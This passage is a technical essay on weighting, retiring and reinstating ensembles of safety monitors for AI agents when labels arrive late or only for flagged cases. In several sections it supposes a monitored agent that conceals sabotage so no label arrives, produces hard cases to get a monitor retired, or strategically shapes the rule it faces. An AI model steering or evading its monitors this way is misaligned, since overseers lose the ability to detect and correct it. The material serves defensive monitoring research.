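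In the main experiment, the algorithm classified 120 simple objects that differed in color, shape and size. The rule changed after 40 objects and again after 80, from "small and red" to "green or round" to "medium or large". By the end of each stretch, the ensemble was almost as accurate as a learner that the researchers had restarted at every change. A single learner that kept everything it had learned did worst. On a larger artificial problem with 50,000 examples and 10% wrong labels, the ensemble reached 96% to 98% accuracy before the later changes, compared with 90% to 94% for an earlier method that replaced members without weighting them.

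Those results are nearly twenty years old and come from problems in which the label arrived immediately after each example, but one finding is still useful. In pilot runs, the removal threshold did not affect accuracy but greatly reduced the number of members. Removing members saved computation, while the gains in accuracy came from the weights and the new members.

Dynamic Weighted Majority also counts all errors equally, so without changes it would favor the silent monitor from the earlier example over the useful one. With its 1% false alarm rate, the useful monitor would make seven errors, enough for removal, in about 700 rounds. At five cases of misbehavior per 10,000 rounds, there is only about a 30% chance that any would have occurred by then, so the algorithm would usually remove the monitor before it had anything to catch.

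### A weight floor instead of removal

A developer who can afford to keep every monitor running can instead stop the weights from falling too far. Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, introduced the fixed-share rule, which adds one step to exponential weights. After each update, every monitor gives up a fraction α of its weight, and the rule divides the total equally among all K. If vᵢ is monitor i's weight after the ordinary update, its new weight is

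wᵢ = (1 − α)vᵢ + α/K

No weight can then fall below α/K, the weight floor. Setting α to zero turns the method back into exponential weights. A developer can instead raise low weights directly to the floor and adjust the others. *Mirror Descent Meets Fixed Share (and feels no regret)* (Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues, 2012) proves nearly the same guarantee for both versions.

The effect on recovery is large. In an example with two monitors, the learning rate is 0.1 and α = 0.001, so the floor is 0.0005. Monitor A is always wrong and monitor B always right for the first 500 rounds, and they swap for the next 500.

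| | Exponential weights | Fixed share |
|---|---|---|
| A's weight after 500 rounds | about 2 × 10⁻²² | 0.005 |
| Further rounds until A has half the weight | 500 | 46 |
| Ensemble's total loss after 1,000 rounds | about 500 | about 59 |

With exponential weights, A has to make up its entire deficit to recover, however long ago the errors were. With fixed share, A's recovery time depends on the floor and the learning rate and hardly at all on how long it did badly, because the sharing step adds to its weight every round and the weight stops falling at about ten times the floor. With exponential weights, the ensemble followed the wrong monitor for almost 500 rounds in a row, yet its regret is less than 1 because each monitor has a total loss of 500.

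If A never improves, the floor is pure cost. The ensemble keeps giving about 0.5% of the weight to a monitor that is always wrong, which adds about 52 to its loss over 10,000 rounds. More generally, let L_S be the lowest total loss of any sequence of monitors that switches S times. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues prove that

H − L_S ≤ [(S + 1) ln K + S ln(1/α) + (T − S − 1) ln(1/(1 − α))]/η + ηT/8

With no switches and α = 0, this bound reduces to the earlier one for exponential weights. For ten monitors, 10,000 rounds and the best settings, the bound is about 272 with one switch and about 484 with four. Both are larger than the no-switch bound of 107, but the benchmark is harder to match because it switches monitors at the best possible times.

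Meanwhile, a weak monitor held at the floor has almost no effect on the ensemble's decisions. At a weight of 0.0005, even the highest possible score adds only 0.0005 to the ensemble's score, so the ensemble would still pass a case that only this monitor flagged.

Monitors that were useful before may deserve a faster return than those that never were. *Tracking a Small Set of Experts by Mixing Past Posteriors* (Bousquet and Warmuth, 2002) modifies fixed share to distribute the shared weight according to past weights instead of equally. In its simulation, three of 20,000 predictors took turns being best over 1,400 rounds, in stretches of 200. Exponential weights found the first good predictor but failed to switch when another became best. Fixed share recovered after every change, and the version with memory recovered faster whenever an earlier leader returned. When one predictor was best for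 only 50 rounds at a time, ordinary fixed share never switched to it and did worse than exponential weights. The version with memory did switch to it after about five such stretches. Such a predictor resembles a monitor that is good at a kind of work the agent does rarely and briefly.

### A retirement test that allows repeated looks

Sometimes the cost of running a monitor does justify retiring it, and the developer then needs to know that its poor record isn't due to chance. An ordinary significance test is designed to be run once, on a fixed number of cases. If the developer repeats it after every new label, a monitor whose recall is exactly at the required level will eventually fail the test.

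A test based on betting avoids this. Suppose the developer requires a recall of at least 0.8. The test starts with a stake of 1 and bets against that claim:

1. For each confirmed case of misbehavior that the monitor caught, multiply the stake by 0.625.
2. For each one that it missed, multiply the stake by 2.5.
3. Retire the monitor if the stake ever reaches 100.

If recall is exactly 0.8, the average multiplier is 0.8 × 0.625 + 0.2 × 2.5 = 1, so the bet is fair. If recall is higher, the bet loses money on average. In either case, as with the drift alarm described earlier, the chance of ever reaching 100 is at most 1%. This follows from Ville's inequality. *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) explains the inequality with a gambler who makes a series of fair bets and has at most a 50% chance of ever doubling their money. The developer can check the result after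 every case, and can pause and resume the test, without weakening the guarantee.

If the monitor's true recall is 0.5, the logarithm of the stake grows by 0.223 per case on average, so the stake should reach 100 after about 21 cases (ln 100 / 0.223). The actual average is about 23, because the stake usually jumps past 100 instead of landing on it. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) identifies this overshoot as the main reason the bound from Ville's inequality is slightly loose in practice. Here the real chance of wrongly retiring a monitor with a recall of 0.8 is about 0.6%. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows how to use that slack to lower the threshold when the number of cases has a fixed limit.

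The test's stake grows in the long run only if recall is below about 0.66. A monitor with a recall of 0.7 fails the requirement, but its stake tends toward zero, so the test will probably never retire it. With multipliers of 0.875 and 1.5, the test would detect a recall of 0.7, but it would need about 170 cases on average. The developer has to decide in advance how bad a monitor must be before retirement is worthwhile.

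If misbehavior occurs 5 times per 10,000 rounds, collecting 23 cases takes about 46,000 rounds, assuming somebody finds and labels every one. Planted test cases can shorten the wait. Testing ten monitors at once raises the chance of wrongly retiring at least one to as much as 10%. A threshold of 1,000 brings that back to 1% but increases the average number of cases needed from 23 to about 33.

The same method can decide when to bring a monitor back. To test the claim that a shadow monitor's recall is still at most 0.6, the developer multiplies the stake by 4/3 for each catch and by 0.5 for each miss. If the monitor's recall has risen to 0.9, the stake reaches 100 after about 25 cases on average. The developer must then choose a starting weight. Dynamic Weighted Majority would give a new monitor the same weight as the highest-weighted one, which is a lot for so little evidence. Starting at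 the floor is more cautious, and in the two-monitor example it would still have let a clearly better monitor take over within about 50 rounds.

### When the test is right and retirement is still a mistake

The betting test doesn't require cases to be independent. *Gaussian-efficient testing by betting on the mean of bounded data* (2026) states that tests of this type need the average to stay the same given everything that has happened before. For the retirement test, it is enough that the monitor has at least a 0.8 chance of catching the next case, whatever came before. An agent can react to the monitor's record without invalidating the test, as long as that chance stays at or above 0.8. But the test measures recall only on the cases that occur, and the agent largely determines what those are.

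Suppose monitor A catches 90% of ordinary misbehavior and 50% of unusually hard misbehavior, while monitor B catches 30% and 85%, respectively. The ensemble flags anything that either monitor flags. For a while, all the misbehavior is hard, and the developer retires A after about 23 cases. The test has made no statistical error, because A's recall on those cases really was 50%. Then ordinary misbehavior returns. B alone catches 30% of it, whereas the two monitors together would have caught 93% if their misses were independent. B's stake shrank during its good period, so the test needs about 22 more cases to retire B, and B misses about 15 of them.

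The test gives the same result whether the agent produced the hard cases to steer the weights or the developer gave it new work. The drift detector from Prinster and colleagues offers a partial remedy, because it also runs a check on the inputs alone. In their example of a hospital model that predicts sepsis, this check reacts if the patients become much older, but not if a new microbe makes the disease more severe at the same age. A similar check on the agent's activity could warn the developer that A is facing different cases. A's old record may then still be a good guide to how it handles ordinary ones. The check would help less if the hard cases were few and looked like normal work.

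A developer could also treat A as a sleeping expert and mute it only on the kind of activity where it does badly. In the example, that would keep A for ordinary cases, where its recall is 90%, and B for hard ones, where its recall is 85%. But someone has to sort the activity into kinds before knowing whether it is misbehavior, and each kind needs its own labels. Two tests of 23 cases each would need 46 cases, or about 92,000 rounds at the rate above.

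## Labels that arrive late

The regret bound of 107 for ten monitors and 10,000 rounds holds only if each label arrives before the next round begins. A label's delay is the number of further rounds that pass before it arrives. A fixed delay is the same every time, for example because reviewers always work one day behind. A varying delay changes for reasons unrelated to the label, such as a shortage of reviewers. An outcome-dependent delay differs between misbehavior and acceptable activity. Delays in monitoring will usually be outcome-dependent, because a reviewer can often dismiss a false alarm quickly, while a miss may go unnoticed until it causes damage.

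On a busy system, many rounds pass during a short delay. At ten million trajectories in five months, the low end of what OpenAI described, about 1,400 trajectories begin every half hour, so a label that takes 30 minutes arrives about 1,400 rounds late.

### What a fixed delay costs

*Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) builds on a method that Weinberger and Ordentlich proposed in 2002 for a fixed delay of D rounds. The developer runs D + 1 separate copies of the weighting rule, which take turns setting the weights. With D = 99 there are 100 copies. Copy 1 sets the weights in rounds 1, 101, 201 and so on, and copy 2 in rounds 2, 102, 202 and so on. The label for round 1 arrives at the end of round 100, before copy 1's next turn. Each copy therefore has the label from its previous turn when it sets the weights again, so the undelayed bound applies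 to each one.

Each copy handles T/(D + 1) rounds. Adding up the bounds for all D + 1 copies gives

Regret ≤ (D + 1) × √(T ln K / (2(D + 1))) = √((1 + D)(T/2) ln K)

The copies' regret bounds can be added to bound the total regret because no single monitor can do better over the whole record than the best monitor chosen separately for each copy's rounds. The total bound therefore grows with √(T(1 + D)) instead of √T. For ten monitors, 10,000 rounds and D = 99, each of the 100 copies has 100 rounds and a bound of 10.7, so the total is about 1,073, ten times the bound without delay.

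No rule can do much better in the worst case. Suppose the monitors' losses stay the same within each block of D + 1 rounds and change only between blocks. No label from a block arrives until the block is over, so the learner effectively plays T/(D + 1) rounds, each with losses D + 1 times as large.

The bound per round depends on the ratio of the label delay D to the record length T, so more traffic doesn't lower it. If labels take 60 days and the record covers 150 days, the bound for ten monitors is about 0.68 per round, whether the agents produce a hundred actions a day or a million. Lowering it to 0.1 would take about 19 years of records.

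Korotin, V'yugin and Burnaev (2019), in *Adaptive Hedging under Delayed Feedback*, point out that the copies also waste information, because each learns from only part of the data and they never interact. The paper analyzes a single Hedge rule that uses every label as soon as it arrives. Its regret is at most (ln K)/η + ηT/8 plus η/4 times the sum of all the delays. In the example, this bound is about 1,510 at the best learning rate, which is somewhat weaker than the guarantee for the copies. The best learning rate falls from 0.043 to 0.003, because a rule with a higher rate would keep shifting weight on old evidence before labels arrived to show the effect of its last shift.

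### Varying delays and random errors

When delays vary, Joulani and colleagues start a new copy only if every existing copy is still waiting for a label. The number of copies is one more than the largest number of labels outstanding at any time, and this backlog replaces D in the bound. A few very long delays hardly increase the backlog. If delays are drawn independently at random and average 99 rounds, the expected number of copies over 10,000 rounds is at most about 180, which raises the bound by only a third compared with a fixed delay of 99.

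Delay does much less harm if the monitors' errors are random. Joulani and colleagues found that delay multiplies regret in adversarial problems but only adds to it in random ones, where outcomes are independent draws from a fixed distribution. The order of the labels then carries no information, so the learner just makes extra bad choices while it waits. Suppose nine of the ten monitors make five more errors per 100 rounds than the best one. A delay of 99 rounds adds at most 9 × 0.05 × 99, or about 45, to the regret of a learner that follows one monitor at a time. In the adversarial case, the same delay raises the bound by 966. Ordinary activity is probably closer to the random case, but a developer who worries about steering can't rely on that.

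Late labels also do less damage when one monitor makes very few errors. van der Hoeven and Cesa-Bianchi (2021), in *Nonstochastic Bandits and Experts with Arm-Dependent Delays*, prove a delayed version of the small-loss bound that holds even if labels reach different experts at different times. The backlog adds to this bound only in rounds where the best expert was wrong. If the best monitor's total loss is 2 and 99 labels are always outstanding, the quantity under the square root falls from T(1 + D) = 1,000,000 to 2 + 2 × 99 = 200, so the regret bound is of order 14 instead of 1,000, before constants and logarithms.

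### Skipping the latest labels

A single extreme delay can ruin some of these guarantees. Thune, Cesa-Bianchi and Seldin (2019), in *Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandits with Unrestricted Delays*, studied a bandit algorithm whose learning rate has to shrink as the longest delay grows, so one label that takes almost the whole record to arrive makes its bound useless. Their solution, Skipper, ignores every label that takes longer than a chosen limit. Losses lie between 0 and 1, so each skipped round adds at most 1 to the regret. György and Joulani (2020), in *Adapting to Delays and Data in Adversarial Multi-Armed Bandits*, achieve much the same by treating an overdue loss as if it had arrived and was zero.

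Skipping late rounds works well if they resemble the others, but poorly if they contain the worst events. Suppose all five cases of misbehavior in the earlier example of 10,000 rounds come to light after the limit. Skipping them adds at most 5 to the bound of 107, but the remaining record contains no misbehavior, so the best monitor on that record is one that never flags anything. If the developer gives a miss 1,000 times the loss of a false alarm and rescales so that a miss counts as 1, the bound still rises by at most 5, but that increase can now represent as much loss as 5,000 false alarms.

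### When the outcome determines the delay

*Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits with Unrestricted Delay Distributions* (Lancewicki, Segal et al., 2021) shows how delays that depend on the outcome mislead a learner. If failures arrive sooner than successes, an option looks worse than it is. The bias can run in opposite directions for different options, so the best one may look worst. In one experiment with three options and 60,000 rounds, successes of the best option and failures of the other two arrived 5,000 rounds late. The standard elimination method dropped the best option, and its regret then grew in proportion to the number of rounds. A method that never drops options favored the wrong ones at first and didn't make up the loss.

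Lancewicki and colleagues count the missing results twice, once as if all were successes and once as if all were failures. The learner drops an option only if its best case is worse than another option's worst case, with a margin for chance. This works, but it can take a long time. They prove that if two options' success rates differ by 0.1, late results in twice that share of cases, or 20%, can be enough to hide which option is better until those results arrive. Two monitors that differ only in how they handle five cases in 10,000 rounds have error rates at most 0.0005 apart, so late labels for 0.1% of the activity could hide which is better.

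Sometimes the wait is informative. *Delay as Payoff in MAB* (Schlisselberg, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies problems in which the delay is proportional to the result, such as choosing the fastest route for data packets. If a packet hasn't arrived after 50 milliseconds, the learner already knows that its travel time is at least that long. Suppose three routes take 10, 500 and 1,000 milliseconds. The packet on the best route arrives first, so the learner can start to favor that route after 10 milliseconds, and the regret that delay adds depends only on the best option's average delay. If longer times are better, as with the time a reader spends on a web page, delay adds more regret because the two best options look identical until the second-best result arrives at 500 milliseconds.

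Schlisselberg, Zhang and Mansour (2026), in *Near-Optimal Stochastic Linear Bandits with Delay*, show that much of this advantage disappears when options share structure and estimating one requires results from another. An option may then have many missing results only because the options used to evaluate it are slow. Even if the best option has no delay, the added regret can be as large as the longest possible delay. This matches an upper bound from Zhang, Wang and Luo (2025), in *Contextual Linear Bandits with Delay as Payoff*.

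Concealed harm violates most of the assumptions behind these results. Activity that nobody has complained about may be harmless, or it may be the best-hidden sabotage. *Stochastic bandits with arm-dependent delays* (Manegueu and Vernade, 2020) addresses a related ambiguity, in which a learner can't tell a result of zero from one that hasn't arrived yet. The delay-as-payoff algorithms also need a known maximum delay, and concealment has none. An agent that hides its misbehavior influences both the outcome and the delay, but Lancewicki and colleagues assume that each pair of outcome and delay is an independent random draw. György and Joulani allow any relationship between losses and delays, but only if both are fixed in advance and don't respond to the learner. Schlisselberg, Zhang and Mansour say that adversarial delays that depend on the loss are unexplored, even for simple bandit problems.

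### How a cautious monitor loses its weight

Suppose an ensemble has two yes-or-no monitors, one cautious and one quiet, that start with equal weights. The cautious monitor raises five false alarms a day, which overnight checks settle. The quiet one raises none. Every tenth day, the agent does something harmful that only the cautious monitor flags. Overnight checks can't settle these cases, and their labels arrive 60 days later. A miss has a loss of 1 and a false alarm a loss of 0.01, so the cautious monitor's true average loss is 0.05 a day and the quiet one's is 0.1. The table shows the monitors' exponential weights with a learning rate of 1.

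| Start of day | Cautious monitor's recorded loss | Quiet monitor's recorded loss | Quiet monitor's true loss | Cautious monitor's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 31 | 1.5 | 0 | 3 | 0.18 |
| 61 | 3.0 | 0 | 6 | 0.05 |
| 91 | 4.5 | 3 | 9 | 0.18 |
| 121 | 6.0 | 6 | 12 | 0.50 |
| 151 | 7.5 | 9 | 15 | 0.82 |

The better monitor loses nearly all its weight before the first miss is discovered on day 70, and it doesn't gain a lasting majority of the weight until day 131. With a threshold of 0.5, the ensemble passes the first 13 harmful cases, but it would have passed one if every label had arrived within a day. A different learning rate would change how small the better monitor's weight gets but not which cases pass.

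Recovery takes longer when the two monitors' daily losses are closer. It takes roughly 60 × m/(m − c) days, where m is the quiet monitor's loss per day and c is the cautious monitor's. If the cautious monitor raised nine false alarms a day instead of five, it would still be the better one, but it would need about 600 days to catch up.

Retiring a monitor makes the damage permanent. A developer who retires any monitor whose weight falls below 0.1 would retire the cautious monitor on day 45, which is 25 days before the first evidence in its favor arrives. Ignoring labels that arrive more than 30 days late would have almost the same effect, because the quiet monitor's misses would never count against it.

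### Three ways to wait for the evidence

One way to handle late labels is to give every round a provisional label and revise it later. *Non-stochastic Bandits With Evolving Observations* (Bar-On and Mansour, 2024) analyzes a form of exponential weights that recomputes all the weights each round from the latest version of every label. For K monitors and T rounds, the regret bound is √(4 ln K × (T/2 + 2E)), where E is the sum over all rounds of the gap between the provisional and true total losses. If the provisional labels are always right, the bound for ten monitors and 10,000 rounds is 215. If five cases of misbehavior are each provisionally labeled acceptable for 6,000 rounds, E is at most 30,000 and the bound rises to about 774. This is much tighter than the bound from treating every label as 6,000 rounds late, but still far too loose to show whether the ensemble catches the five cases.

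Provisional labels help the cautious monitor only if they allow for misses that haven't surfaced. Labeling every case acceptable until a problem surfaces would give the same results as the table above. The developer could use older records to estimate that the quiet monitor misses one case every ten days, count 0.1 misses a day against it, and replace the estimate with the real count after 60 days. The estimate doesn't have to identify individual cases. In Bar-On and Mansour's bound for this kind of hint, errors in opposite directions cancel within the period of delay, so a correct average is nearly enough. If the estimate were below 0.05 a day, the cautious monitor would still lose weight as before.

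Another approach is to score only matured cohorts, meaning activity old enough for its labels to have arrived. Schlisselberg, Cohen and colleagues do this for some of their estimates. Because this method selects rounds by age alone, labels that arrive quickly don't get extra influence. The table below compares the methods over 150 days with 15 harmful cases. The total loss counts each of the ensemble's misses as 1 and each of its false alarms as 0.01.

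| Method | Harmful cases passed | False alarms | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use labels as they arrive | 13 | 110 | 14.10 |
| The same, but retire below a weight of 0.1 | 15 | 5 | 15.05 |
| Charge the quiet monitor 0.1 a day until the real count is in | 0 | 750 | 7.50 |
| Score only activity at least 60 days old | 1 | 705 | 8.05 |

Matured cohorts do well here partly because the weights stay equal for the first 60 days, so a flag from either monitor is enough to reach the threshold of 0.5. With more monitors or a higher threshold, the equal starting weights might protect less. The scores are also always 60 days old, so a developer who replaces the agent every month would be weighting monitors by their performance on an agent two versions back.

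The betting test that decides when to bring back a shadow monitor should also count only matured cases. Suppose half of all misbehavior is conspicuous and comes to light within a day, and the shadow monitor catches all of that half and none of the rest. Its recall is 0.5, but if the test counted labels as they arrived, the first 17 could all be catches. At a factor of 4/3 per catch, they would take the stake past 100 and reinstate the monitor.

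The developer can also forbid retirement until the labels have matured. In the example, this doesn't save any of the first 13 cases, because the cautious monitor's weight still falls, but it lets the monitor recover. Lancewicki and colleagues' best-case and worst-case count gives a more precise rule. On day 45, the cautious monitor has a recorded loss of 2.2 and four unsettled flags. If all four were misbehavior, the quiet monitor's loss would be 4. If none were, the cautious monitor's loss would be 2.24 and the quiet monitor's would be zero. The ranges overlap, so the developer should not retire either monitor yet. The drawback is that a bad monitor stays in use, and keeps sending false alarms to reviewers, until its flags are settled.

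Both waiting rules need a cutoff, and harm can stay hidden past any cutoff. A 60-day limit would have closed the record on Anthropic's January 2026 incident in March, five months before anyone found it. For delays without a known maximum, Schlisselberg, Zhang and Mansour choose the sample before any results arrive, wait for nearly all the results, and count the missing ones at their best and worst possible values. This still requires nearly all the labels to arrive eventually, which they won't if nobody reviews the activity that the monitors passed. If the transcripts and monitors still exist when an incident surfaces, the developer can reopen old cohorts and correct the weights. The correction can restore a monitor's influence, but it can't change the decisions the ensemble already made using the old weights.

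## Labels that exist only for flagged cases

Some labels never arrive because nobody reviews most of the activity that the monitors pass. Lakkaraju and colleagues named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), with bail as their main example. A judge finds out whether a defendant would miss a court date only by releasing that defendant, and the released defendants are not a random sample. Labels are selective when the decisions being evaluated also determine which outcomes anyone observes. For a monitor, that decision is whether to flag an activity.

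D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls testing an algorithm on a lender's past decisions. Repayment records could settle who was right when the algorithm would have refused a loan that an officer had approved, but there was no repayment to check when it would have approved a loan that an officer had refused. An ensemble's records have the same gap because only flagged cases are labelled. They can be used to check whether a new monitor would have avoided some of the ensemble's false alarms, but not whether it would have caught anything the ensemble missed.

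### Why reviewed flags give precision but not recall

Take the earlier monitor that flagged 15 of 20 cases of misbehavior and 100 acceptable actions out of 10,000.

| | Misbehavior | Acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged and reviewed | 15 | 100 | 115 |
| Passed | unknown (really 5) | unknown (really 9,880) | 9,885 |

Precision is the fraction of flags that turn out to be misbehavior. It uses only the top row, so the developer can compute the 13% given earlier. Recall uses the left column, half of which is missing. As far as the developer can tell, there could be anywhere from 0 to 9,885 misses, so recall could be anywhere from 100% to 0.15%. The false alarm rate also depends on a missing number, but this hardly matters when misbehavior is rare. The rate is 1.0% whether the passed activity contains 5 cases of misbehavior or 100.

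Medical researchers call the same problem verification bias. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* explains that the definitive test for a disease may be invasive or expensive, so people who screen positive are more likely to receive that test.

Statisticians usually correct a skewed sample by reweighting it, so that the labeled cases stand in for similar unlabeled ones. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that such corrections often fail when decisions determine which cases get labeled, even if the data include every factor that influenced those decisions. For example, if an ensemble of monitors flags only activity that scores above a fixed threshold, activity below it has no chance of review, so there are no labeled cases to stand in for it.

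Lakkaraju and colleagues' method, contraction, uses differences in leniency between judges. The most lenient judge's cases have the most known outcomes, so the researchers have an algorithm choose more defendants to detain from among those the judge released. Once the release rate matches a stricter judge's, they compare the algorithm's results with that judge's. A developer could do something similar with records from a period when a monitor's threshold was unusually low. This would show which cases a higher threshold would miss, but only among those the low threshold flagged.

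### Comparing monitors without knowing the total

Comparing two active monitors is easier than measuring either one. Suppose reviewers check every flag from both and find that monitor A caught 40 cases of misbehavior and monitor B caught 30. Then A missed ten fewer cases than B, however much misbehavior there was, because any case that neither flagged is a miss for both.

Nobody reviews the activity that only a shadow monitor flags. D'Amour explains a result by Ben-Michael and colleagues that a randomized trial can measure exactly how two live decision systems differ in quality, but can only set limits for an offline system, such as a shadow monitor, whose decisions nobody acts on. Suppose a shadow monitor flags 50 actions that the ensemble passed, and a miss has a loss of 100 and a false alarm a loss of 1. If all 50 were misbehavior, acting on those flags would have cut the ensemble's loss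 by 5,000. If none were, it would have added 50. Reviewing the 50 actions would show the actual change in loss, but running the monitor in shadow for longer wouldn't narrow the range.

### Apple tasting

Learning theorists study selective labels under the name "apple tasting". A packer who wants to remove bad apples learns whether an apple is bad only by tasting it, and can't sell it afterwards. In a monitoring version, each round runs as follows:

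1. A piece of activity arrives, and each monitor votes to flag or pass it.
2. The learner, here the weighting rule, flags or passes it.
3. After a flag, a reviewer supplies the label. After a pass, the learner finds out nothing.
4. A miss or a false alarm adds 1 to the loss, whether or not the learner ever hears of it.

*Apple Tasting Revisited* (Grant and Leslie, 2021) gives card fraud as a practical example, since a company learns whether a transaction was fraudulent by investigating it. The paper also classifies apple tasting as an "easy" partial-feedback problem, meaning that worst-case regret over T rounds grows like √T. It grows like T^(2/3) in "hard" problems and like T in "hopeless" ones. Ignoring constants, regret after 10,000 rounds would be 100 for easy problems, about 464 for hard ones and 10,000 for hopeless ones.

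To achieve the √T rate, the learner has to flag some activity that looks acceptable. Helmbold, Littlestone and Long, who introduced the problem, calculated how much. They assumed that some rule available to the learner is always right, and that the learner would make at most M misses if it saw every label. Their modified learner flags everything the original would, and flags the rest with a small probability q. The random flags cause at most qT false alarms over T rounds. But the learner now discovers only a fraction q of its misses, so it makes about M/q misses before discovering M of them. The sum qT + M/q is smallest at q = √(M/T), where it equals 2√(TM). With M = 4 and 10,000 rounds, the learner flags 2% of the activity it would have passed and makes at most 400 extra errors. If a miss counts 100 times as much as a false alarm, the best q is ten times as large, or 20%.

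That argument needs a rule that never errs. Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in *Apple Tasting*, drop this assumption by adapting exponential weights. Their algorithm flags with probability

p = (1 − η) × (total weight of the monitors that voted to flag) + η

After a flag, the learner divides each monitor's loss by p, the probability that the case was flagged, before updating the weights. If p was 0.11, an error counts as about 9, because the learner reviews only about one such case in nine. Each monitor's estimated loss, averaged over the random draws, therefore equals its true loss, including on rounds that nobody reviewed. The regret over T rounds with K monitors is at most 3√(T ln K). For ten monitors and 10,000 rounds, that bound is 455, compared with 107 when every label arrives.

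However, the random flags are unlikely to catch rare misbehavior that the monitors miss. In this example η is about 0.011, so when every monitor votes to pass, the algorithm still flags about one action in 93. If all ten monitors miss the same five cases, the algorithm has only about a 5% chance of flagging any of them.

Raman and colleagues also classify problems by how fast the number of errors must grow when some rule in the learner's collection is always right. The total is either constant, of order √T, or proportional to T. It stays constant if the learner can avoid all misses while raising only a limited number of false alarms. This is possible with ten monitors if one of them is perfect. The learner flags a case whenever any remaining monitor does, and after a false alarm it drops every monitor that flagged the case. It never misses anything and raises at most nine false alarms. But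 if the best monitor is very good rather than perfect, the learner drops it after its first false alarm.

The √T cases include collections in which exactly one of infinitely many kinds of action is misbehavior. Flagging every untested kind would then cause endless false alarms. If instead all kinds but one are misbehavior, the learner makes at most one error.

A learner can avoid random flags, but its error bound is larger. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (Chase and Mehalel, 2025) gives an algorithm that counts how often it has overruled each rule's vote to flag, and flags once enough of these counts build up. If the best of n rules makes k errors over T rounds, the algorithm makes on the order of √(T(k + ln n)) errors, while a randomized one makes about k + √(T ln n). With 10,000 rules, 10,000 rounds and k = 100, that is about 1,050 errors for the deterministic algorithm and 400 for the randomized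 one, ignoring constant factors. The deterministic bound holds with certainty instead of on average, and it is the same against an adversary who reacts to the learner's decisions.

In *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami, 2026), the learner may choose the order in which it examines the cases, as reviewers can with a backlog of stored transcripts. If some rule is always right, this adds a fourth possible rate, in which the number of errors keeps growing but no faster than the logarithm of the number of cases. Otherwise, regret still grows roughly like the square root of the number of cases, or in proportion to it.

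### Agents that change what the learner sees

*Strategic Apple Tasting* (Harris, Podimata and Wu, 2023) studies cases where the people being judged react to the decision rule. A lender announces a rule, and T applicants arrive one at a time, each with d features, such as the entries in a credit report. Every applicant wants the loan and can alter their features by up to a distance δ. The lender sees only the altered features, and learns the outcome only for loans it grants.

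If the applicants are a random sample from a varied population, the lender can keep regret to about √T over T applicants. It raises the bar by δ, so that nobody who falls short of the original bar under its current estimate can reach the new one by altering their application. Applicants in this model alter no more than they need to, so altered applications land exactly on the bar. Anyone strictly above it must have been honest, and the lender learns only from these "clean" cases, which become scarce as the number of features, d, grows. The bound multiplies √T by roughly d^(5/2)/(1 − δ)^(d/2), which is about 10,000 for ten features and δ = 0.5, with feature vectors scaled to length 1. Taken at face value, the bound is uninformative for fewer than about 100 million applicants. Harris and colleagues therefore also offer a simpler method, which accepts everyone for a while and then commits to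 a fixed rule, with regret of order d × T^(2/3).

When an adversary picks the applicants, the bound becomes T^((d+1)/(d+2)). At 10,000 rounds, this is 464 with one feature and about 4,600 with ten, which is almost half a unit per round. The lender can't tell from an altered application what the same person would have submitted under another rule, so each round provides evidence only about the rule in use.

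These guarantees don't carry over to a single persistent agent. Each loan applicant appears once and cares about one decision, so no applicant has a reason to alter anything while the lender is accepting everyone. A persistent agent would have a reason, because those rounds determine the rule it faces later, and it could accept a worse result now to get a more favorable rule. Lending also exposes successful cheating, since the applicant gets the loan and the repayment record then reveals the lender's mistake, whereas an agent that deceives a monitor gets a pass, which produces no label.

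### Estimating misses from the overlap between monitors

Ecologists face a similar gap when they count animals they can't see, and their capture-recapture method offers a rough estimate of recall. Suppose monitor A catches 40 cases and monitor B catches 30, of which 20 are the same. B caught 20 of A's 40 cases, so its recall on them is 50%. If B does equally well on all misbehavior, its 30 catches are half of the total:

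Estimated total = 40 × 30 / 20 = 60

The monitors found 50 different cases between them, so the estimate implies that both missed ten. A's estimated recall is 40/60, or 67%.

If there are another 40 cases that neither monitor can detect, perhaps because the evidence is in a file that neither one reads, the true total rises to 100. The estimate stays at 60 because A still has 40 catches, B still has 30, and they still share 20. It would also stay at 60 if there were 4,000 hidden cases.

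| Cases in the denominator | A's recall | B's recall |
|---|---|---|
| The 50 that either monitor caught | 80% | 60% |
| The estimated total of 60 | 67% | 50% |
| The true total of 100 | 40% | 30% |

Investigators in a screening trial can compute only the kind of figure in the top row. *Estimates of sensitivity and specificity can be biased* points out that if two tests both miss a case and no doctor diagnoses it during follow-up, the investigators count the patient as healthy.

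The ratio between the two recalls is 4 to 3 in every row, so the developer can still rank the monitors, but only at the thresholds that triggered the reviews. *Bias in trials comparing paired continuous tests* describes a problem at other thresholds. Suppose one test gives a sick patient a score just too low to trigger the definitive test, the other test also misses the illness, and no symptoms appear. The first test would have caught the case at a lower threshold, but the record lists the patient as healthy, so an analyst would count a false alarm. According to the paper, this bias can lead researchers to choose the wrong test.

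The estimate of 60 depends on the two monitors missing cases independently. If B were a copy of A, both would catch the same 40 cases and the estimate would be 40, implying perfect recall. Monitors built on similar models will tend to make the estimate too low in the same way. Specialized monitors tend to make it too high, because a monitor for code changes and one for shell commands share few catches. The estimate is also unstable when counts are small. If one monitor catches 4 cases, the other catches 3, and 2 are shared, the estimate is 6, but with only 1 shared it would be 12.

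Two very different sources, such as a monitor and staff reports, are more plausibly independent, but both may still tend to catch the same obvious cases.

### When a monitor triggers the reviews that score it

Selective labels do more damage when the monitors' weights determine which cases get labeled. Suppose two yes-or-no monitors, H and L, have weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and the ensemble flags a case when its weighted score reaches 0.5, so a flag from H always leads to a review and a flag from L alone never does. Out of 100 cases of misbehavior, H catches 30 and L catches 60, including 20 that both catch.

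| | H | L |
|---|---|---|
| True catches | 30 | 60 |
| Catches on record | 30 | 20 |
| Misses on record | 0 | 10 |
| True recall | 30% | 60% |
| Recall on record | 100% | 67% |

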